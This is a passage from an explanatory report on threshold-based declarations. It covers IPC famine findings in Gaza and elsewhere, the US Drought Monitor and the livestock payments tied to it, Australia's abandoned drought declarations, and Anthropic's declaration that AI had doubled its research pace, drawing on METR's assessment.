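The committee has stood by its finding. A household survey by UNICEF and its partners in June 2026 found acute malnutrition in only 1.3 per cent of young children, but UNICEF warns that the result can neither confirm nor disprove assessments of earlier periods.

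Israel also rejected the much milder findings of July 2026. *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (Halabi, 2026) reports COGAT's complaint that the IPC had not contacted Israeli officials and had ignored their data. COGAT said that 1.8 million tons of food had entered since the ceasefire, or about 3 kilograms per person per day, and that food prices had fallen by 72 per cent. The IPC agrees that supplies improved a great deal, but reports that 83 per cent of households had no source of income, and food in the market doesn't help people who can't afford it. The IPC also put child malnutrition in its best category in every governorate it could analyse, which would be surprising if it were determined to exaggerate.

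### Forecasts that prevent themselves

COGAT also criticizes the IPC for its March 2024 projection, because the deaths it implied did not occur. The committee answers that a warning is successful if it brings enough aid. It describes a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies increase hunger, the IPC issues an alert, more supplies enter, malnutrition eases, and the restrictions return a few months later.

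Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the IPC's accuracy, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that if the assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong". A forecaster who is always too pessimistic would have the same record, so the record alone can't distinguish effective warnings from exaggerated ones.

Suppose two forecasters each warn of famine in ten places. For each forecaster, donors respond fully to eight of the warnings, and none of those places has a famine. The other two places get no extra help, and famine occurs in both of the first forecaster's but neither of the second's. Only the unaided places show which forecaster was more reliable, since none of the others had a famine. In practice, there are few such places, and surveyors often can't reach them.

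This limits what researchers can learn by comparing projections with later assessments. HeiGIT, a research institute in Heidelberg, describes a study of Somalia from 2017 to 2025 that makes this comparison. Researchers have to account for how much aid arrived after each projection, or they will count successful warnings as errors.

The committee argues that the warning brought the aid and that the aid prevented the famine. The second claim is easier to support in Gaza. Supplies began to increase in early August 2025, and aid expanded greatly after the ceasefire. Admissions for malnutrition peaked in August and had fallen to under 3,000 by March 2026. This timing is consistent with aid being responsible.

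It is harder to show that the IPC's warnings led to the increases in aid. The first increase came days after the alert of 29 July, but other pressures on Israel could have caused it. That increase can't have been a response to the famine finding, which was published more than two weeks afterward. The larger increase followed a ceasefire.

A forecast is easier to test if it specifies what will happen with and without aid. The IPC did this in July 2026, when it projected that 1.4 million people in Gaza would be in Phase 3 or worse by the end of the year, and 1.9 million if food aid stopped. Nobody can check the second figure unless aid stops, but partial cuts provide some evidence. The number of people receiving food parcels fell from 2.13 million in November 2025 to 1.49 million in May 2026, but child malnutrition was still very low in June.

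That could mean that the population is less dependent on aid than the IPC thinks, or that the effects take time to appear. The IPC expected further cuts and projected that malnutrition would rise from 1.3 per cent in June to between 5 and 10 per cent in the second half of 2026. If rations shrink and the next household survey still finds a rate of 1 or 2 per cent, the projection was too pessimistic. The same result would be very little evidence against the projection if donors restored the rations.

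The worst case in the 2026 projection for Baidoa, in southern Somalia, involved flooding that did not occur. Aid can't prevent a flood, so nobody can credit the warning with preventing that part of the scenario. The warning wasn't necessarily a false alarm either, because it described what would happen if there were a flood. Judging it requires estimating how likely a flood was when the IPC issued the projection, and checking across many such projections whether the worst cases occur about as often as forecasters expect.

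To tell a prevented famine from a false alarm, an analyst needs to know the conditions attached to the forecast, whether they came about, how much aid arrived and when, and what happened in similar places that received less. A forecaster can easily write down the conditions in advance, but comparing places that received different amounts of aid is much harder. In May 2026, for example, the supplementary feeding programme in Gaza reached 89 per cent of its target in Deir al-Balah and only 33 per cent in North Gaza, yet the IPC put malnutrition in the same category in both. Better food supplies in general probably helped both areas, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened without any aid.

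### Governments and armed groups that block the data

North Gaza had no classification in August 2025, although the committee thought conditions there were as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse. Anyone who can keep surveyors out of an area can therefore make a finding of famine there less likely.

The IPC's origins help explain why governments have so much influence over its findings. According to CNBC Africa, Nicholas Haan, then working for the UN in Somalia, wanted a system in which foreign experts and Somali leaders would assess hunger together. Local people helped gather the evidence, and Haan says this made them more willing to accept hard decisions about where to send aid. The arrangement works less well when the participating government is fighting in a war that is causing the hunger.

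Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey, members of the Famine Review Committee, have studied how states, donors and the analysts themselves try to influence famine analysis. Governments and armed groups have interfered at different stages. In Yemen, the Houthi movement has blocked or delayed surveys in territory it controls. In South Sudan, surveyors collected the evidence, but the government refused to endorse the 2020 finding that famine was likely in Pibor.

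In June 2021 the IPC estimated that about 350,000 people in and around Ethiopia's Tigray region were in Catastrophe. Ethiopia's government did not endorse the analysis, and the IPC's work in the country then stopped. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, the day before the IPC reported that famine had spread.

The month before, in November 2024, the IPC had changed its rules so that its own experts can take over an analysis that a national working group would normally run. This weakens a government's power to stop a finding by withdrawing or refusing to agree, and the IPC did publish the Sudan finding. The July 2026 analysis of Gaza likewise came from the IPC's global office, with a note that it did not necessarily reflect the views of those involved in Palestine.

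One drawback of the rule is that a government can more easily dismiss an analysis as foreign if it took no part in it. The rule also doesn't improve access to the affected area. Experts in Rome can interpret a survey without the government's consent, but they still need that consent to send surveyors through its checkpoints.

Blocked data can matter greatly for one area while hardly affecting a national total. The June 2026 survey in Gaza left out about 358,000 people, 17 per cent of the population, in places surveyors could not safely reach. Malnutrition in those places would have to be about 23 per cent to raise Gaza's overall rate from 1.3 to 5 per cent, where the IPC's second category starts. The overall result is therefore fairly reliable. But a rate of 20 per cent in the excluded areas would be an emergency, and the survey would have missed it entirely. There is some reason for concern,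 since UNICEF reports that many of the people in Phase 4 lived near the Israeli military's line, where aid had trouble getting through.

Hunger data are also missing well outside war zones. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* describes the 2026 edition of an annual report on food crises, which had its lowest coverage in a decade. Of the 65 countries and territories selected, 18 had no usable data on acute hunger. The reasons included restrictions on collecting or sharing data, lack of money and the low priority some governments gave the work.

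### Do aid agencies inflate hunger?

COGAT's accusation resembles donors' long-held suspicion that aid agencies exaggerate hunger to raise money. In 2021 the IPC asked a group of American researchers to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois. The result was *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, by Lentz, Michelson, Baylis and Kim. They interviewed 21 people who produce or use the assessments, and many believed that the numbers were too high, but the researchers' statistics indicate that the assessments undercount hunger.

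They began with a method that economists use to study taxes. If a higher tax rate starts at an income of 50,000 and an unusual number of people report 49,900, some of them are probably adjusting their figures. Economists call this pile-up on one side of a threshold bunching. The important threshold for the IPC is 20 per cent of people in Phase 3 or worse, at which an area counts as in crisis and in need of urgent help. A working group that wanted to attract money would tend to put doubtful areas at 20 per cent or just above.

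The researchers took 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. The working groups had mostly rounded this share to the nearest 5 per cent. The researchers counted the assessments at each value and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out values around the threshold. The curve estimates how many assessments would have fallen at each value if the threshold had no effect.

| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Area in crisis? | Assessments compared with the curve |
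|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 46% more |
| 20% | Yes | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | Yes | 15% fewer |
| 30% | Yes | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15 per cent roughly equals the shortfall in the three rows below it. Working groups appear to have moved many areas from just above the threshold to just below it.

This depends on the assumption that the true shares follow a smooth curve. The assumption is reasonable, since nothing about hunger changes at 20 per cent, and the result held when the researchers used other curves. But the method can't identify which areas the groups moved. The paper also overstates the result when it concludes that 46 per cent of locations in Phase 2 probably belong in Phase 3 or worse. If there are 146 assessments at 15 per cent where the curve predicts 100, the surplus is 46 out of 146, or about a third. That share applies only to areas assessed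 at 15 per cent, not to all of Phase 2.

Bunching also accounts for only about 6.5 per cent of the undercount that the researchers estimate. They estimated the rest with a second method, which they could apply to only 1,849 assessments in 15 countries, where they had the household survey results that the working groups used. These surveys measure hunger in several ways, such as how varied people's diets are, whether anyone went a whole day without eating, and whether the family has skipped meals or sold its belongings. Each measure implies a share of people in Phase 3 or worse. The researchers averaged these shares for each area and compared the average with the working group's decision.

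The averages add up to 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, and the official assessments to 226.9 million. By this measure, the IPC missed 66.2 million people, more than one in five. The working groups estimated below the average more often than above it in 14 of the 15 countries. Because the IPC assessed some areas repeatedly, both totals count some people more than once. Neither is the number of hungry people in the world at any one time.

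Nobody knows the true number. The average of several imperfect measures is only a benchmark, and the IPC trains its analysts not to rely on it. If dietary measures exaggerate hunger in a region where people normally eat a monotonous diet, a group is right to discount them. When Lentz and colleagues dropped one measure at a time, the undercount remained, so a single bad measure can't explain it, but most of the measures could still run somewhat high. They also calculated a total of 488.2 million by using whichever measure gave the worst result in each area, which is best read as an upper limit.

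A more convincing test would check which estimate better predicts something surveyors can measure directly, such as child malnutrition a few months later. According to UC Santa Barbara, the team is now studying how well the various measures predict malnutrition.

The undercount was larger where the measures disagreed more, which suggests that the working groups were being cautious. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups choose lower numbers when in doubt because they fear being accused of exaggeration. If she is right, donors' suspicion is making the figures too low. The groups may also lower their estimates because they expect aid to arrive. The researchers could check this only in Afghanistan, where they found a slight effect that might be due to chance.

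The study is good evidence against the general charge that the IPC inflates hunger, at least around the line between Phases 2 and 3. It can't show that the famine finding in Gaza was correct, because the researchers found no undercount at Phase 4 and above, and their data contain only one famine. A system that is too cautious on average can still misjudge a particular case, especially one that attracts far more attention than a routine rural assessment.

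### The same evidence, weighed differently

A companion study, *Inside the black box*, uses the same 1,849 assessments to examine whether working groups treat similar evidence in similar ways. It found that 97 per cent of the classifications fell within the IPC's guidance, but this test was easy to pass. If one measure pointed to Phase 1, another to Phase 2 and a third to Phase 3, any of the three phases counted as consistent.

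The measures often disagree by that much. In areas where the working group put 30 per cent of people in Phase 3 or worse, a measure of how families cope with food shortages implied about 20 per cent on average, and a measure of diet implied 67 per cent. An area could be just inside the crisis category or far into it, depending on which measure the group relied on.

To find out which measures the groups relied on, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

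$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + \text{other factors},$$

where $y$ is the share of people that the group put in Phase 3 or worse, and each $x$ is the share implied by one of the measures. The weight $b_1$ shows how strongly the group's estimate follows the first measure. If it is 0.3, an area where that measure is 10 points higher will tend to get an estimate 3 points higher. No group sets such weights deliberately, but its decisions imply them.

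The weights differed between countries, which might reflect local knowledge, since a question about selling livestock is of little use where few people own any. But the weights also changed between rounds within the same country, which is harder to explain that way.

Some of the other patterns are odd too. When groups lacked one of the two measures of how varied people's diets are, they gave more weight to all the remaining measures. They should have leaned more heavily on the other diet measure, since the two often use the same questions. In one set of assessments, the groups gave a measure of coping more weight when identifying Phase 4 than Phase 3, although the IPC's manual says that this measure can't distinguish between the two phases.

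The measures explain only about half of the variation in the groups' estimates. The rest could come from good reasons that the researchers couldn't see, such as a failed harvest or a food delivery since the survey, or from political pressure or one persuasive person in the meeting. The US recession committee has also changed its weights, favouring employment in 2001 and output in 2003, but it published its reasons, so critics could argue with them. IPC working groups deliberate in private, and the researchers recommend that they record why they trusted some measures more than others. In Gaza, such a record might have shown why the famine committee preferred the survey that found 36 per cent to the one that found 12 per cent.

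## Drought maps and drought declarations

An IPC famine classification doesn't oblige anyone to send food, but the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map of drought in the United States, can trigger mandatory payments. If the map shows extreme drought in any part of a county during the grazing season, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) must pay every eligible rancher there who applies. The people who draw the map therefore know that moving a line a few miles can change these payments by millions of dollars.

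### Drawing the map

The U.S. Drought Monitor map comes out on Thursdays and covers conditions up to Tuesday. The National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln produces it with USDA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and climate agency. Its categories depend on how rare the dry conditions are for the place and time of year. The percentile bands below come from the Monitor's *Drought Classification*.

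| Category | Name | Percentile of the local record | Conditions at least this dry occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Abnormally dry (not yet drought) | 20 to 30 | About 3 years in 10 |
| D1 | Moderate drought | 10 to 20 | 1 year in 5 |
| D2 | Severe drought | 5 to 10 | 1 year in 10 |
| D3 | Extreme drought | 2 to 5 | 1 year in 20 |
| D4 | Exceptional drought | 0 to 2 | 1 year in 50 |

If a weather station has 100 years of rainfall records, the two driest years fall in D4, the next three in D3 and the next five in D2. Rainfall is always compared with the local record. The Colorado Climate Center points out that an average year's rain in Alamosa would count as exceptional drought (D4) in Fort Collins, also in Colorado.

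The map is based on more than 100 indicators, including rainfall, soil moisture, snowpack, river flow, groundwater and the state of vegetation. About a dozen climatologists and meteorologists take turns as its sole author, usually for two weeks at a time. IPM Newsroom's *Federal drought relief policies leave some farmers out to dry* describes how one of them, Brian Fuchs, works. He starts from the previous week's map and the last author's notes, looks at dozens of data sources, and follows the discussion on an email list of around 500 people, which he calls an "instantaneous peer review". Like famine analysts, the map's authors call their method convergence of evidence, but one person makes the final decision on the map.

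The indicators often conflict. In the spring of 2026, a volunteer weather observer in Hayden, Colorado, reported wetter conditions than normal, while the map showed severe drought there. According to the Colorado Climate Center, April and May had been wet. But a record warm and dry winter had left very little snow in the mountains, and the Yampa River, the area's main source of irrigation water, was very low. Spring rain helps the grass in May, but farmers who irrigate depend on the river for the rest of the summer. The mapmakers give snowpack extra weight in the West for this reason. A rancher near Hayden whose unirrigated pasture was green could reasonably have drawn the map differently.

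Experts had argued over the same river basin in July 2012, when Walton (2012) listened to one of their weekly conference calls. A government meteorologist wanted to lower the Yampa basin's rating from D4 to D3 because some rain had fallen. Others replied that one more dry week would reverse the change. The group advised waiting a week and left the decision to that week's map author.

The Drought Monitor publishes a new map every Thursday, so waiting a week does little harm. Unlike the recession committee, it doesn't commit to an onset date, so it can publish two days after its data end and move a line again the following week.

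The map is published quickly, but it isn't an early warning. DTN (2026), an agricultural news service, calls drought a lagging indicator because the map sums up the previous weeks, months and sometimes years. DTN gives the example of a farmer in central Illinois whose fields flood after six inches of rain but are still in drought on the map, because the long-term rain shortage remains large.

### What one more week is worth

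The biggest regular payments linked to the map come from the Livestock Forage Disaster Program, which covers part of the cost of feed when drought ruins grazing land. Congress created the programme in 2008, let it lapse in 2011, then made it permanent in 2014 and paid for the missed years, according to *Livestock Forage Disaster Program (LFP)* (Whitt, 2024), a report for Congress. The programme has no fixed budget, so total spending depends on the weather, the map and how many ranchers apply.

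Ranchers used to receive payments for severe drought (D2) only after their county had spent eight consecutive weeks in that category. Congress lowered the threshold in July 2025. The Federal Register's *Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions* (2026) sets out the new rules, which apply to losses from the start of 2026. Ranchers now receive one monthly payment if their county is in D2 for four consecutive weeks, and two if it is in D2 for seven weeks out of eight. Congress did not change the triggers for D3 and D4.

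The monthly payment depends on the kind of animal. The U.S. Drought Monitor lists a feed cost of $41.40 a month for an adult beef cow in 2025, and the programme pays 60 per cent of that, or $24.84. The last column applies that rate to a herd of 100 cows, assuming that the rancher's land could normally feed them all.

| Rating of any part of the county in the grazing season | Monthly payments before 2026 | Monthly payments from 2026 | For 100 cows, new rules |
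|---|---|---|---|
| D2 for 3 weeks | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| D2 for 4 consecutive weeks | 0 | 1 | $2,484 |
| D2 for 7 weeks out of 8 | 0 | 2 | $4,968 |
| D2 for 8 consecutive weeks | 1 | 2 | $4,968 |
| D3 at any time | 3 | 3 | $7,452 |
| D3 for 4 weeks, or D4 at any time | 4 | 4 | $9,936 |
| D4 for 4 weeks | 5 | 5 | $12,420 |

A fourth week in D2 is therefore worth $2,484 to this rancher, and the fifth and sixth weeks add nothing. In a county with 40,000 such cows, the fourth and seventh weeks would each cost the government about $1 million. A single week in D3 would cost about $3 million, even if the county had never been in D2. The real totals would be somewhat lower because no rancher can receive more than $125,000 a year. A mistaken D3 would trigger the payments even if the map's author corrected it the following week.

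Every drought trigger in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Livestock Forage Disaster Program* uses the phrase "in any area of the county", which makes the exact position of a line matter even more. If a map author draws a D3 patch whose edge touches a county's north-west corner, the whole county qualifies.

The Livestock Forage Disaster Program paid out more than $12 billion from 2008 to 2022, in 2022 dollars, including more than $3 billion in 2012 (Hrozencik, 2024, *Livestock Forage Disaster Program payments highest during years with severe, widespread drought*). In Whitt's inflation-adjusted figures, payments rose from $186 million in the 2020 fiscal year to $1.777 billion in 2023. USDA expects the new triggers to add $343 million a year.

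Other programmes use the same ratings. The Farm Service Agency, which runs these programmes for USDA, reports that ranchers received extra relief for drought and wildfire losses in 2023 and 2024 equal to 43.2 per cent of their forage payment, more than $1.289 billion in total. A crop relief programme of about $16 billion covers drought losses only in counties that had eight consecutive weeks of D2 or any D3 (Federal Register, 2025).

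The map also triggers disaster designations, which give farmers access to emergency loans. Since July 2012 USDA has designated a county almost automatically after eight consecutive weeks of D2 in the growing season, or as soon as any part of it reaches D3. On the day the rule took effect, USDA said 1,016 counties qualified. Congress's 2025 change to the grazing programme doesn't seem to have affected this rule. Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Designates Multiple States as Natural Disaster Areas Due to Severe Drought* (2026), published in May, still gives eight weeks as the trigger. So the same week's map can now qualify a county for grazing payments but not for emergency loans.

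### Reports that follow the money

Each map carries its author's name and contact details. David Simeral, one of the authors, told MPR News that the work was "physically and emotionally draining". He has to justify his decisions to politicians who want more federal aid for their districts and to the ranchers who would receive it.

The best evidence on this pressure comes from Missouri's 2018 drought, which Smith, Burbach and colleagues studied in *Whose Ground Truth Is It?* (2021). Anyone could report local conditions to the Mitigation Center through an online form. The center received 1,414 reports from Missouri that year, while the previous record for any state was 209.

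The timing suggests a link between the drought reports and federal aid. In early July, local news media explained how many weeks of D2 or D3 drought farmers needed to qualify for aid, and said farmers could help by reporting conditions. State officials and the Missouri Cattlemen's Association also asked for reports. D3 first appeared on the map of 12 July, and people submitted 509 reports that week, more than in any other. Missouri's ranchers eventually received $76.7 million for 2018, 16 per cent of the aid programme's payments for the year.

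Smith and colleagues then checked whether people reported more often at some drought levels than at others. They counted the weeks each county spent at each level from May to October, and worked out how many reports would have come from each level if people had reported at a constant rate. They did the same for a network of trained volunteers who measure rainfall all year.

| Level on the map | Public reports, expected | Public reports, received | Trained volunteers, expected | Trained volunteers, received |
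|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 40 | 43 | 37 |
| D0 | 328 | 168 | 38 | 36 |
| D1 | 332 | 309 | 38 | 30 |
| D2 | 214 | 555 | 25 | 40 |
| D3 | 124 | 339 | 14 | 12 |
| D4 | 40 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In D2 the public sent 2.6 times as many reports as expected and the trained volunteers 1.6 times as many. The volunteers probably sent more because there is more to report in a severe drought. Money, the publicity campaign, or both could explain the rest of the increase. The worst-hit counties, those in D4, sent only three reports, although hardship alone should have prompted many. Ranchers there had little left to gain, since they already qualified for four of the five possible payments. But D4 also arrived in August, when the campaign was fading, so the low count doesn't prove that people stopped reporting because they had little left to gain.

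In a survey the next spring, 30 per cent of the 236 reporters who replied said their main motive was to change the map. Their reports about their pastures could still have been accurate. Trained volunteers nearby described similarly dry conditions in the same weeks, and a substantial part of Missouri ended up in D3 or D4.

The map's authors were wary of the new reports. Seven of the twelve answered a survey that autumn, and none of the seven had used the reports in drawing the 2018 maps, though four had not been on duty at the time. One said the link to the forage programme cast serious doubt on the reports' credibility. Six of the seven wanted individual observers who reported consistently over time. The reports did influence the map indirectly, because Patrick Guinan, the state climatologist, used them alongside other evidence in his recommendations to the authors. Guinan and Fuchs are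 both co-authors of the study, so this is partly an account of their own conduct. By 2020, six of nine authors surveyed had used such reports, mostly as a prompt to look harder at the data or ask local experts, and one had moved a line on the map.

The Drought Monitor's published policy is that reports are never the sole justification for changing a category. This is a sensible way to handle evidence from interested parties, since an author can still use a report to decide where to look. But organised farmers still have an advantage. Reagan Bluel, who advises dairy farmers for the University of Missouri, told IPM Newsroom that the map responds faster in counties where farmers send in photographs. A county of older farmers with "flip phones" may be just as dry and get less attention.

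Famine working groups seem to shade their estimates downwards at the crisis threshold, while Missouri's ranchers pushed for more severe drought ratings. The Missouri study can't show whether such pressure affects the finished map, because honest reports and successful lobbying could produce the same map. The 2025 law has created a good test. If the map's authors tend to give in to pressure, spells of D2 that just reached eight weeks should have been suspiciously common before 2026, and spells that just reach four weeks should become more common now. Weather would be an unlikely explanation for that shift, since the law doesn't affect rainfall.

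### The farm outside the line

Wilburn Harris keeps about 70 cattle in Drexel, Missouri. In one drought year the forage programme paid him nearly $11,000, and he told IPM Newsroom that without it he would probably have had to sell many of his animals. The next year the rain stopped in August. The map showed his county in D2 in September, about a month after his pasture had begun to fail. A week later some rain fell, the county went back to D1, and he received no payment.

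The new rules would not have helped him either, because the county had one week of D2 and he needed four. If the map had shown D2 when his pasture failed, the county would have had about five weeks of it. He would still have received nothing under the old rules, but the new ones would have given him one payment, roughly $1,740 if all 70 animals were adult cows. A month's lag in the map, which hardly matters to someone studying the history of droughts, would have cost him that whole payment.

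Zack Leasor, Guinan's successor as Missouri's state climatologist, thinks the map is sound but the policies attached to it leave people out. He imagines seven weeks without rain that destroy a pasture, followed by a tropical storm in the eighth. Under the rules at the time, the rancher would have received nothing for D2. Congress has since changed the rules, and a rancher with seven weeks of D2 out of eight now receives two payments.

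His other complaint is about geography, which the new law doesn't address. The map can't show every pasture, and its publishers advise against using it to infer specific local conditions. Because eligibility also depends on the county, a rancher 40 miles from a patch of D3 but in the same county can claim three monthly payments for a modest loss of grazing, while one a mile from the patch but across the county line may get nothing for a ruined pasture.

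Fuchs replies that people misunderstand both the map and the aid. The map's authors adjust its lines by hand using many kinds of data, so a dry month on one farm may not move a line. The aid, he says, is meant only for "the worst of the worst droughts". He also thinks it is good that nobody consulted the map's authors about the relief programmes, because this keeps science and policy separate.

The first point is fair. The second applies much better to D4 than to D2, which by definition covers conditions that occur one year in ten, and Congress plainly wants to pay for relief in those conditions. Science and policy are also less separate than Fuchs suggests. The National Drought Mitigation Center says it produces the map independently of the relief programmes, but USDA runs those programmes and its staff take turns drawing the map.

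Leasor would let farmers apply individually when their county misses the threshold. That would help people like Harris, but officials would have to inspect farms and judge losses one by one. USDA introduced automatic disaster designations partly to get rid of that paperwork. A compromise would be to pay in proportion to the number of weeks of drought. One week more or less would then be worth a few hundred dollars to a rancher with 100 cows instead of $2,484, so there would be much less reason to dispute it.

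### When dry becomes normal

Defining drought by rarity works only if the climate stays roughly the same. Suppose a county's annual rainfall has averaged 400 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 80, and follows a normal distribution. The driest 10% of years, rated D2 or worse, then get less than about 297 millimetres, and the driest 2%, rated D4, get less than about 236. If the average falls and those thresholds stay the same, years that fall below them soon stop being rare.

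| Average rainfall | Years in D2 or worse | Years in D4 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mm | 10% | 2% |
| 360 mm | 22% | 6% |
| 320 mm | 39% | 15% |

Updating the baseline so that 320 millimetres counts as normal would return D2 to one year in ten, but the grass would be no better off. A year with 250 millimetres of rain would drop from D3 to D1, and the rancher would lose all three monthly payments.

In practice the baseline moves slowly, as new years join the record. If the record holds 80 years of the old climate and 20 of the drier one, the county is in D2 or worse about 28 per cent of the time, instead of 39. The Colorado Climate Center warns that what ranked as D3 dryness thirty years ago might rank as only D1 or D2 today. So where an area is drying out, the map can show drought far more often than the definitions imply and still rate a given shortage of water as less severe than it once did.

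This is already happening in the American West. *Emergent Trends Complicate the Interpretation of the United States Drought Monitor (USDM)* (Li, Smerdon and colleagues, 2024) compares the map's record since 2000 with the frequencies its categories imply. *The US Drought Monitor is a critical tool for the arid West* (Hayley Smith, 2024) reports that parts of California were in D4 for 18 per cent of the period, nine times the expected 2 per cent. In the simple model above, average rainfall would have to fall by about 1.1 standard deviations to produce that increase.

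It is less clear that the change is permanent. Eighteen per cent of 22 years is only about four years, so one or two long droughts could produce it. Mark Svoboda, who co-founded the Drought Monitor and directs the Mitigation Center, told Hayley Smith that earlier droughts lasting decades had eventually given way to wetter periods. He said that whether this one will too is the "hundred-billion-dollar question". The fishing port had the same problem, but here a single observation may last several years, so evidence of a lasting change builds up very slowly.

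The researchers suggested extending the baseline to include wetter periods before the current drought. Hayley Smith says this would reduce the frequency of extremes, which may be true on average over the whole longer record. But it would increase their frequency in this decade, which looks drier when compared with more wet years.

The choice of baseline affects the payments. If the old baseline is kept, an emergency programme gradually becomes a permanent subsidy for keeping cattle on land that can no longer feed them. Adopting a new one reduces the aid just as the drier climate becomes established. Jason Smerdon, one of the researchers, argues that a region that is always dark red on the map needs long-term planning instead of short-term relief. Svoboda points out that redefining "normal" would mean changing all the policies that depend on it. Climatologists' estimates of how rare a dry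 year used to be don't determine how much of a permanent change taxpayers should cover.

The map can also fail to show a crisis. Southern California was never in D4 during the study period, even though millions of people around Los Angeles faced their strictest water restrictions ever. Their water comes from far away, and the category describes how unusual local conditions are, not whether people have enough water. Svoboda told Walton in 2012 that, because of growing demand, a D1 or D2 drought might do the damage that once took a D3 or D4.

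### Australia gives up declaring drought

Australia tied aid to rare droughts for about two decades and then stopped. Its National Drought Policy of 1992 treated drought as a normal business risk that farmers should manage themselves, except in "exceptional circumstances". To qualify under the criteria that governments agreed in 1999, an event had to occur no more than once in 20 to 25 years on average, which is about as rare as D3. It also had to cause a severe fall in farm income lasting more than a year, and it could not be predictable or part of a long-term change in the industry.

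In Australia, a state government usually prepared a case for a particular area, an advisory council examined it, and the federal minister decided. There was no weekly map with automatic triggers. Farmers inside a declared area could apply for income support and for subsidies of up to 80 per cent of the interest on their loans, but their neighbours across the boundary could not, even if they had received the same rain. Australians called this the "lines on maps" problem. Enlarging the declared area doesn't solve it, because farmers just outside the new boundary are still excluded.

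The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, reviewed the system in *Government Drought Support* (2009). It found that about 70 per cent of grain, livestock and dairy farms in drought areas had managed without drought assistance over the previous six years, while some other farmers had been on income support continuously since 2002. The commission considered the declarations unfair and wanted to end them. It also objected to the interest subsidies because they gave the most to farmers with the most debt and could reward those who had prepared badly, which would be true even if every boundary were in the right place.

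Australia's science agency, CSIRO, and its Bureau of Meteorology tested the rarity criterion against climate projections in *An Assessment of the Impact of Climate Change on the Nature and Frequency of Exceptional Climatic Events* (2008). They projected that years that would once have been exceptionally hot would soon occur every year or two. They concluded that the existing trigger no longer suited a changing climate, and that drought policy might work better without one.

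The last declarations lapsed in 2012. Since July 2014, farming families with low enough income and assets have been able to claim a time-limited Farm Household Allowance, whether the cause is drought, falling prices or something else. Officials have to examine each family's finances, which takes longer than checking a map, but no one has to decide a drought's boundaries or start date.

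## Thresholds that AI companies and laws already use

At least one AI company has begun making declarations similar to the drought declarations that Australia has given up. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for research progress accelerated by AI. The speed-up had no obvious first day because researchers had been handing more of their work to AI systems month by month, so the company had to decide when it was large enough to count.

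The statement appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

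### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, is close to being able to do this.

The other threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

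The policy measures "twice as fast" against two baselines, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw without such help. Suppose Anthropic would expect an index of model ability to rise 10 points a year without that help, and the fastest sustained rise it saw was 12 points a year. A rise of 20 points in a year would be double the first baseline but only about 1.67 times the second. Doubling both would take a rise of 24 points.

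The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. Including expected doublings makes sense because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is done. A change of pace is also hard to distinguish from normal variation at first, like the decline in the fishing port's catch.

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

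### Measuring the speed-up

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the declaration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

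METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures overall performance on benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

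The interval includes the threshold of 2, so the index doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, as possible explanations for that gap.

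METR also tentatively estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress can therefore speed up because people found a better technique, and a benchmark trend alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause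 is that or AI doing the research.

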